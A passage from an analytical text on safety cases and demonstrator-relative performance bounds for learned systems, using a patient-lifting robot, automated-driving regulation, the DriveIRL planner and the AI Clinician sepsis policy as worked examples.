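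Supervision is most useful before the patient leaves the bed. A patient falls one metre in less than half a second, too fast for a nurse at the controls to intervene, but the robot can raise the patient by two centimetres and wait while the nurse checks every strap.

Each premise of the case has at least one defeater:

| Premise | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has learned the task that the nurses intended | The performance bound, recalculated under every defensible prior | The nurses share an unsafe habit, or no feature records something they care about |
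| Dangerous states arise in at most one in 951 lifts | 10,000 supervised lifts | Staff gave the robot the easier patients during the trial |
| The protective functions miss at most 0.95% of dangerous states | 314 staged tests | One fault disables both the policy and the monitor |
| Force limits prevent crushing | Measurements on a dummy with pressure sensors | A limit that is safe for most patients injures one with fragile bones |
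| A protective stop leaves the patient safe | Tests of the brakes and of lowering without power | The patient can't breathe properly in the position where the robot stopped |
| A nurse notices a badly fastened sling | Drills with deliberately misplaced straps | After thousands of uneventful lifts, the nurse confirms without looking |
| The robot in use is the one that was tested | Records of software versions and sling types | An update changes the policy after the tests |

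Some of these defeaters have straightforward answers. The hospital can randomly assign patients to the trial, and the developer can repeat the tests after each update. The defeater for supervision is harder. The EU's machinery rules, in a copy published by Certifico, list "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" as an ergonomic principle. An argument that relies on a nurse watching every lift closely for years conflicts with that principle. Occasional drills can measure how often nurses miss a bad strap, and the safety case should use that rate instead of assuming they always look.

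The bound appears in only one row, and the drop-rate calculation doesn't use it. If the developer withdrew it, the limits on $d$ and $m$ would still stand. Someone could fairly ask whether the bound is worth including.

The bound is worth including in the safety case for two reasons. First, the supervised lifts show how often the robot gets into dangerous states, but they provide little information about whether it handles patients as the nurses would want, for example by not rushing someone in pain. The bound addresses this directly if the features include such things. Second, the bound costs far less to obtain than 10,000 supervised lifts, so a developer can use it early to find a policy worth testing. The bound is still not evidence about drops, and the developer should state this in the argument that links this premise to the top claim.

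### Current rules for such a robot in Europe

A robot that lifts patients would probably count as a medical device in the EU. Campbell (2026), a safety engineer at the testing company Intertek, recommends four standards to manufacturers of powered patient lifts: ISO 10535 for hoists, IEC 60601-1 and IEC 60601-1-11 for medical electrical equipment, and ISO 14971 for risk management. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10535 covers mobile and fixed hoists for people with disabilities, and the slings and other supports that hold the person. DIN's *Assistive products* describes a planned amendment to align ISO 10535 with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation.

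A patient-lifting robot is a machine as well as a medical device. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, classes surgical robots and electrically adjustable patient beds as both. Where a relevant machinery hazard exists, such a device must also meet the machinery requirements that are more specific than the medical ones.

Those requirements will change when the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of machinery that need third-party assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure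 safety functions. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* adds that the high-risk list also includes machines that contain such systems.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before it goes on sale. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from training, whether or not learning continues afterwards. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in the broader reading, but a cautious developer should plan for it. On this reading, a learned monitor that decides when to stop the lift needs third-party assessment. A load sensor wired to a brake isn't covered, which is another reason to use conventional protective functions where they are adequate.

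The rules specific to AI will come later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

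Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (August 2026) objects that this leaves learned safety components in machines without equivalent binding rules in the meantime. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, interprets the change as reorganising duties, with an effect that depends on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's objection is partly valid for the transition period, although the AI Act's high-risk requirements for products won't apply until 2 August 2028 either.

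Medical devices stay directly under the AI Act. If the lifting robot's device class requires third-party assessment and its learned policy counts as a safety component, the high-risk requirements will apply to it from the same date, except where the Commission decides that medical-device law already gives equal protection. The amended definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health or safety. A policy that lifts patients seems to meet this definition, even if its purpose isn't to protect them.

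None of the main ISO robot standards fits this robot well. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft of a new edition of ISO 13482, was in its approval phase in June 2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), focuses on non-medical robots and has no requirements for transporting people. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has also had a major revision, which according to OEM Magazine makes its functional-safety requirements explicit and incorporates the earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. The developer can borrow test methods from it, but its limits are for factory workers, not patients with broken hips. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, meant to cover what industrial and service robots have in common, was still a working draft in April 2026.

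For now, a developer would have to combine the hoist standard for the mechanics, the medical electrical standards for the power supply and controls, and the ISO 14971 risk-management process for hazards from the learned policy. The performance bound would go into the risk-management file with the nurses' accident record, the prior and the results of the staged tests.

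## Automated driving: comparison with a competent and careful driver

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations body that writes vehicle standards voted for the first worldwide rules on automated driving. Under these rules, a self-driving vehicle has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A demonstrator-relative bound also compares a machine with a person, but it uses the drivers the developers happened to record for the training set rather than a legal ideal.

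### The UN rules and their status

Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the vote covered two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how their legal effects differ. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include the EU members, Japan and South Korea. These countries recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether to write it into national law.

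Both texts apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as motorways in dry weather. The manufacturer must present a safety case, like the one for the lifting robot, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It must also run an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service, and report safety-relevant incidents to the authorities.

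The rules set no crash rate that a vehicle must achieve. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft template, notes that the template has no quantitative performance requirements and that the safety case must instead show that the remaining risk is not "unreasonable". Some requirements are absolute in form, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". A small performance gap can't satisfy such a requirement, because a limit on average return still allows some collisions.

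No. 185 is not yet in force. According to the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General notified the contracting parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both gave the period as about one month, which is wrong for No. 185.

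The UN committees are already preparing to apply it. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that indexes their documents, lists a first workshop on implementation on 15 October 2026 and proposals for a second phase of rule-making. One of these, from Japan, concerns end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan worries that such a model is a black box, which makes it hard to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The United Kingdom has pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 lack specific provisions for assessment.

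The template has no direct legal effect in the United States. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments by the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, says each country is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy it into law, though it may still influence what American regulators accept as good evidence. China has its own mandatory standard for highly automated vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its benchmark is an attentive and skilled driver, according to the Russian motoring site Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*.

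### How the legal standard differs from a bound

| | Demonstrator-relative bound | Competent and careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The recorded drivers, or the best return under the reward they seem to pursue | A driver described in law and guidance |
| Quantity compared | Expected return, which can include progress and comfort | Safety |
| Evidence | A calculation from demonstrations, often in a model of traffic | A safety case with simulation, track and road tests |
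| After approval | Stays the same until someone recalculates it | The manufacturer keeps monitoring and reporting |

The average driver can crash much more often than a careful one. Suppose that people drive carefully for 90% of their miles and crash once per million of those miles. For the other 10% they are tired, distracted or drunk, and crash 16 times per million miles. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles, so a system that matches it crashes 2.5 times as often as a careful driver. In the notation used for the lifting robot, a developer who trained a system on these people's driving would need a certified excess $\Delta$ of −1.5 crashes per million miles to meet the legal standard.

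The developer could train only on miles that were driven carefully, but would need a way to identify them. A recording of a driver's path may not show whether the driver was tired.

### Defining the driver

No. 185 treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept", and UN experts are drafting guidance on how to apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed passage that leaves much of the definition to the manufacturer. The manufacturer should explain how it determined the concept and how it took national differences into account. The passage gives two approaches as examples, without presuming that either is better. In a reference-driver approach, the manufacturer could model how such a driver would respond to a situation and compare the vehicle with the model. In a behaviour-based approach, it could list what such a driver does, such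 as slowing down near a school, and check the vehicle against the list. A manufacturer that relies on data about a population of drivers should select, process and interpret them appropriately.

The guidance is still a draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN forum will consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027.

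Letting manufacturers define the competent and careful driver is understandable, since a motorway lorry and a city taxi face different hazards, but small choices in the definition can decide whether a vehicle passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s². A driver who reacts in one second stops after 28 metres, while one who takes one and a half seconds hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. If the manufacturer assumes the slower reaction, a vehicle that hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h matches the reference driver. An assessor should therefore ask for the assumed reaction time and the evidence for it before looking at the result.

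According to the British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver for automated lane keeping: one skilled enough to be admitted to the training programme for driving examiners. A developer could recruit demonstrators by the same criterion, which would bring the training data closer to the legal standard. The data would still fall short, because drivers who meet the criterion can get tired.

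### Britain's ten principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to publish a statement of safety principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use the roads. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The Department for Transport opened a consultation on its draft on 17 June 2026.

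The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" a careful and competent driver. The Department considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier put forward three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much.

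The draft describes careful driving in ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. The Department says people find it easier to describe good driving this way than with statistics. British driving-test and vehicle-approval officials have also adapted driving examiners' assessment framework for use with automated vehicles.

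The Department considered but left out a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target. Accident rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash statistics are available only after the vehicle is on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise it.

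These are good reasons not to make approval depend on a number that nobody can measure yet. The Department's view that vehicles showing careful behaviours will collectively be as safe as careful drivers is less convincing. This inference is fairly reliable for people, because someone who anticipates hazards well in a test probably also recognises a pedestrian in an unusual coat, but a learned system may pass the same test and fail to recognise that pedestrian. The Department accepts that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, and the Act requires the government to monitor their performance every year.

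One principle in the draft applies directly to learning from demonstrations. When a safety claim relies on comparisons with human drivers or on data derived from them, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules. Recordings of drivers who roll through stop signs would fail this condition, however small the performance gap between the system and those drivers. A developer would also need to justify using an American data set to support a claim about British roundabouts.

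The consultation has closed. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, supports both the level of the standard and the use of behaviours instead of numbers, but asks for further guidance. The Department still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament has to approve the final statement.

### Waymo's crash record

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by the company covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, the fleet had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. Waymo also claims 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for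 property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

This is much better evidence of safety than a performance bound, because it is based on actual crashes and claims and doesn't depend on an inferred reward, prior or traffic model. The two studies measure harm in different ways and reach similar results, although Waymo supplied the vehicle data for both. The Department cautions that the findings concern one operator and may not hold for others or for Britain.

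This comparison is with drivers in general, but the legal standard is higher. In the invented population above, careful drivers crash 60% less often than the average, so a fleet that crashed 85% less often would be much safer than they are. But serious crashes are rare, and a percentage based on a few of them is imprecise. Suppose human drivers would be expected to have 13 serious crashes over the distance the fleet drives, and the fleet has two, a reduction of 85%. At 95% confidence, the fleet's true expected number could be as high as 6.3, so the assured reduction is only about 52%. This shows that the fleet is safer than the average driver, but not that it is safer than the careful one.

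Simulation allows a direct comparison with an attentive driver. Waymo has modelled a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the developing conflict. Engineers reconstruct a dangerous situation, put the model in the vehicle's place and check whether it avoids the crash. The Department thinks such an ideal driver may resemble a careful and competent one under some definitions.

This method has an advantage over crash statistics because it uses something close to the legal reference and doesn't require people to be hurt first. But its result depends on the model's reaction time and on which conflicts the engineers choose. It also tests only how the vehicle responds to conflicts, so it can fail to detect that the vehicle gets into them more often than a careful driver would.

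### What the mileage can show about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. At the 2013 American rate used earlier, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 54% chance of driving that distance without a death. Even a record of no deaths would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate nearly five times the human one.

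Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this point in the 2016 RAND study behind the earlier figure of 275 million fatality-free miles needed to show that a fleet matches the human rate. They estimated that showing a fleet is 20% better would take about 11 billion miles.

The distance needed to show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers falls quickly if they are much safer. Suppose their true fatality rate is 80% below the human rate. Human drivers would be expected to cause 6.3 deaths over about 580 million miles, so two or fewer deaths in the fleet would show with 95% confidence that it is safer. A fleet with the assumed rate has an 87% chance of passing this test. A large operator could therefore reach a conclusion about deaths within years, as long as its advantage on deaths is similar to its advantage on injuries. The national rate would be a poor benchmark here, because it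 includes fast rural roads where city taxis never drive.

Less serious events can give earlier warning. The European Commission has presented research on safety performance indicators to the UN working group, in a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The researchers tested how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving, using recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, ranking them by this distance would rate the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time.

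Indicators like this can show that a software update has made a vehicle follow too closely. They are weaker evidence about the number of deaths, because close following may not predict crashes as it does for human drivers when a machine reacts faster than they do but misclassifies a parked lorry.

### A better average can move the risk

An automated fleet can reduce total deaths and still make the roads more dangerous for some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians. Automated vehicles reduce occupant deaths to 25 but raise pedestrian deaths to 45. Total deaths fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths rise by 50%.

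Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, object to judging automated vehicles by the net result because the average can improve while risk shifts onto particular road users, who may get none of the benefit. Someone who never rides in a robotaxi, for example, has little reason to accept a greater chance of being hit by one.

The opposing view is that approval should depend on a positive risk balance, meaning that the vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving endorsed this condition in 2017. Its proponents can reply that, in the example, 30 more people die each year the city keeps its human drivers, and that they are real people even though nobody can name them in advance. The Department for Transport similarly argues against a standard higher than careful and competent, because extra requirements would probably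 delay deployment and its safety benefits.

Checking each group separately is also difficult in practice. If pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths, showing that their fatality rate has not risen takes five times the mileage, or about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death. For children or wheelchair users it would take far more. A regulator that required such proof in advance would be unable to approve any system.

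But the objection doesn't depend on that proof. A manufacturer can report injuries by type of road user, test detection of children and wheelchairs on a track, and investigate when one group does worse. Waymo's figures already separate some types of road user, and show large reductions in injury crashes for each of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. This is evidence against a transfer of risk to any of these groups as a whole, at least for injuries in the places where Waymo drives.

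The British draft includes both conditions: road safety has to improve overall, and vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This seems the right combination, though the draft doesn't explain how large an increase would be disproportionate. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers for injured people, want the draft to go further. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, they argue that the expectation that vehicles "be considerate around" vulnerable road users appears weaker than the careful and competent standard.

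This problem is worse for a performance bound. If the reward function has one feature for all collisions, the learned policy can replace car collisions with an equal number of cyclist collisions without changing its reward. Separate features for each group would make the swap visible, but would prevent it only if each group also had its own limit.

### A learned planner on the Las Vegas Strip

Inverse reinforcement learning has also been used to drive a real car in dense urban traffic. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe DriveIRL, a planner developed at the self-driving company Motional. They call it the first planner of its kind to drive in such traffic.

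DriveIRL works in three stages. Hand-written code first generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories along the route, from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter, also hand-written, then removes those it classifies as dangerous. Finally, a neural network, the only learned component, scores each remaining trajectory, and the car follows the one with the highest score. Motional's engineers trained the network on about 330 hours of driving in Las Vegas to make the human expert's choices probable under the softmax, applied here to whole trajectories instead of single actions.

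The filter checks what would happen if the car followed a trajectory for one second and then braked at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle braked at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the trajectory if the distance to the road user ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. When the car and the one ahead are both travelling at a steady 36 km/h, this requires a gap of at least 17 metres, or slightly more because braking force takes time to build up.

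The guarantee depends on the assumption about other vehicles. If the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s² instead, as many cars can on a dry road, the gap would have to be about 24 metres. DriveIRL could often still avoid a crash by braking harder than the filter assumes, but the filter's check no longer proves that it will. An engineer can find this assumption by reading a few lines, whereas it is hard to find such an assumption in a network of 88,700 parameters.

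Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the planner on 3,000 recorded scenarios, each ten seconds long. They compared it with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car, and with a car that simply keeps its lane and speed:

| Planner | Distance from the expert's driving | Collision score | Tailgating score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | 2.20 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
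| DriveIRL without filter | 2.35 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.48 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| Constant speed | 3.96 | 0.161 | 0.166 |

The last two rows show that closeness to a demonstrator can be a poor measure of safety. The constant-speed car stayed closer to the expert's driving than the Intelligent Driver Model did, but its collision score was 32 times as high. People drive at a roughly constant speed most of the time, and the constant-speed car differs from them in the few seconds when they brake.

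The filter appears to help, though it slightly reduces progress and comfort. If the collision score is the share of scenarios with a collision, the filter cut the number of those scenarios from about nine to three, a difference that could be due to chance. The recorded vehicles didn't react to the planner, so some of the collisions would probably not happen in real traffic, where the car behind can brake.

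Safety checks also mattered during training. None of the generated trajectories exactly matches what the expert did, so the network learns from the closest one, and this small mismatch can turn a safe demonstration into an unsafe training example. When Phan-Minh and colleagues allowed the closest trajectory to be possibly unsafe, the collision score in a smaller test rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

After further tests in simulation and on a closed course, the car drove on the Las Vegas Strip with a trained operator on board. The test rules required the operator to take over in construction zones, at bus stops and for emergency vehicles. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator also intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only when required.

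These drives show that the planner can handle heavy traffic, sudden braking and cars cutting in. They are too short to show that it is safe, or that the filter made it safer on the road. At a rate of two interventions in 8.8 miles, a car would still complete 6.9 miles without one about 21% of the time. Phan-Minh and colleagues don't give a performance bound. Even a tight bound would have applied to the scoring network, while the protection against hitting the car ahead came largely from the filter and the operator.

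## Medicine: comparison with clinicians

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Intensive care doctors who treat it must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe a system that learned to make these decisions from hospital records. They claim that the value of its choices is "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians.

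This is a demonstrator-relative claim, with the clinicians as demonstrators. But the researchers specified the reward themselves rather than inferring it from the clinicians' behaviour, so the case shows which difficulties remain even when the reward is known.

### How the AI Clinician learned

The training data covered 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, and the test data covered 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and assigned the measurements at each step to one of 750 states. They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with a discount factor of 0.99. The test data included only survival to the end of the hospital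 stay, so they used that instead of 90-day survival for testing.

They then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action and calculated the policy with the highest expected return in the resulting model. As a precaution, they excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

A reward based on survival avoids several problems from earlier sections. It needs no prior over reward functions, and speed or comfort can't offset a death. But it omits other outcomes, so a survivor whose kidneys never recover counts the same as one who goes home healthy.

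### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Nobody had treated patients with the new policy, so its value had to come from records of patients whom clinicians had treated differently. This is off-policy evaluation. The method here, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient's history a weight according to how well the treatment matches the new policy:

$$w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_L(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V^L=\frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}.$$

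Here $\pi_L$ and $\pi_D$ are the probabilities that the learned policy and the clinicians choose the recorded action, and $R_n$ is the patient's return. If clinicians give a low dose 20% of the time in some state and the policy always gives it, the weight of a patient who received it is multiplied by five at that step. A patient who received anything else has a weight of zero.

Komorowski and colleagues kept every patient in the calculation by assuming that the policy takes its recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other 24 actions. But a single mismatch between the clinician's action and the recommended one still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400 compared with a match, if clinicians were equally likely to choose either action.

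They built 500 models from different random samples of the Boston data, used resampling to put a 95% lower bound on the value of each model's policy, and kept the policy with the highest lower bound. That bound was above the 95% upper bound on the clinicians' value. On the other hospitals' patients, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians.

These values can be converted into death rates with a rough formula from Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. If a share $m$ of patients die and an average stay lasts $T$ steps,

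$$V\approx\gamma^{T}\left(100(1-m)-100m\right).$$

With 14 steps, the clinicians' value corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The policy's value corresponds to about 1.4%. Even without discounting, the policy's mortality would be 8%, against 22% for the clinicians. The researchers themselves reported that trials of new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality for 10 to 15 years. It is much more likely that the estimate is wrong than that different doses of two existing treatments would prevent most of these deaths.

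Choosing the highest of 500 lower bounds also introduces an upward bias. Suppose all 500 policies were exactly as good as the clinicians, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest estimate would appear about 15 points better than the clinicians, and its 95% lower bound would still be about 7 points above its true value. Testing on other hospitals' patients guards well against this bias. However, when the researchers kept the policy fixed and modelled the clinicians in 500 different ways, the policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

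Errors in the model of the clinicians matter because every weight is divided by the probability the model gives to the clinicians' action. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that poorly calibrated models of the clinicians can make the estimates highly inaccurate. If doctors choose an action 20% of the time and the model estimates 10%, the weight at that step is twice what it should be. Thirteen such errors in a row would multiply the overall weight by about 8,000.

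### Few matching patients

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained a similar policy on the same Boston database and checked how many patients its estimated value depended on. Of 3,855 test patients, only about 25 had received the treatment the policy recommended at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients at every step.

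Long histories make this almost unavoidable. If clinicians agree with a policy on 80% of decisions, independently at each step, they agree on all 13 decisions only 5.5% of the time. Twenty-five patients are also too few to support a strong claim about mortality. If two of them had died, the observed rate would be 8%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 23%, above the whole group's 21%.

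Patients whose treatment matches a policy may also be unusually healthy. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to outperform every other policy, including the clinicians' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment could match it, and they were already less ill. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a no-drug policy also outscored the clinicians' policy in most of the AI Clinician's published estimates. They argued that a policy may not be evaluated on hard cases if it acts differently from the clinicians.

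Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agree in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the method evaluates the no-drug policy on the healthiest patients. They deny that this explains their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. That shows the policy hasn't simply learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment happened to match the policy were typical. The short stays of Gottesman and colleagues' 25 patients suggest that such patients may not be.

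### Hidden reasons for treatment

More data would not correct for information that doctors used but nobody recorded. Suppose 30% of the patients in some state look worse than their measurements suggest, perhaps because of mottled skin. Whatever the dose, 40% of these patients die, as do 10% of the rest. If doctors give high doses only to those who look worse, the records show 40% mortality at high doses and 10% at low ones. A learner would estimate that low doses save 30 lives per hundred patients, although the dose makes no difference. Statisticians call the unrecorded appearance a confounder. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can verify that the data include every confounder.

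The AI Clinician's other main evidence was that patients died less often the closer their doses were to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues obtained similar U-shaped mortality curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and the recommendations of all three policies looked much like zero because most dose levels were tiny compared with the highest one.

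### Recommendations that are rare in practice

Komorowski and colleagues defend the policy's safety by noting that it chooses only among treatments that clinicians gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, but in the other 237, almost a third, 5% or fewer had. If 5% of patients matched the recommendation at each step, only one in 8,000 would match three in a row.

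A learner can also prefer rare treatments for a bad reason. Gottesman and colleagues' learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died, so other treatments looked promising on the basis of only a few records.

Small modelling choices also changed the recommended treatments. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

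Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system from its published description and reported a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for hours while their version recommended no treatment. They also objected to the four-hour time steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers with vasopressors within one step, the data for that step can show normal pressure and a vasopressor, so the system may learn to recommend the drug for patients with normal pressure. This objection is convincing, but the single patient is weak evidence about the original system because, as Komorowski and colleagues reply, Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only patients who had received both treatments.

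Both sides agree that the system was not ready for patients, and Komorowski and colleagues call it a proof of concept. But *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, a trade-press report, made the stronger claim that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. Retrospective records can't establish that, because they don't show what would have happened to the same patient under the other decision.

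In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues conclude that learning from such records is most reliable for refining existing practice. When a policy stays closer to what clinicians do, more patients in the records will have received the treatment it recommends, but it has less room to improve on the clinicians' decisions.

### Retrospective evidence in 2025 and 2026

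Recent studies use larger data sets and newer algorithms but still depend mainly on estimates of this kind. *ABC’S of AI*, a commentary for clinicians, discusses OVISS, a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin in more than 14,000 patients. OVISS estimated that mortality would have been lower if doctors had followed its model (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The commentary explains the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce such a result by itself. For an odds ratio of 0.81 and a common outcome, the standard formula gives about 1.46. An unrecorded advantage could therefore account for the whole apparent benefit if patients who had it were about 1.5 times as likely to receive the recommended treatment and their risk of death was lower by the same factor. A factor of about 1.3 could make the benefit statistically uncertain. Doctors'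 unrecorded impressions of how ill a patient is could plausibly be that strong a confounder. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, which appears to describe the same study, adds that patients whose care matched the model's advice died less often, but this finding is open to the same objection as the U-shaped curves.

*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a higher expected return for its learned policy than for the clinicians' in 3,070 patients from one database and 372 from another. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and hypothesis-generating.

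Results from one hospital department may also fail to transfer to another. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) summarises an attempt to assess the AI Clinician for use in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of the patients there had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment.

### Counting hazardous recommendations

An assessor can check a policy for specific hazards without estimating its value, because its recommendation for each recorded state is known. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, following the AMLAS method. With expert clinicians and the medical literature, they defined four hazardous decisions, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. The table shows how often the recorded clinicians made each one when a patient was at risk (pressures in mm Hg):

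| Hazardous decision | Decisions at risk | Clinicians' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95: maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure at most 55 and low pressure in the central veins: no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Blood pressure at least 75, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid: maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

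Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the original policy recommended 20,079, about 7% fewer. The policy did significantly better on three of the four hazards. The difference was not significant on the remaining hazard, which had the fewest cases.

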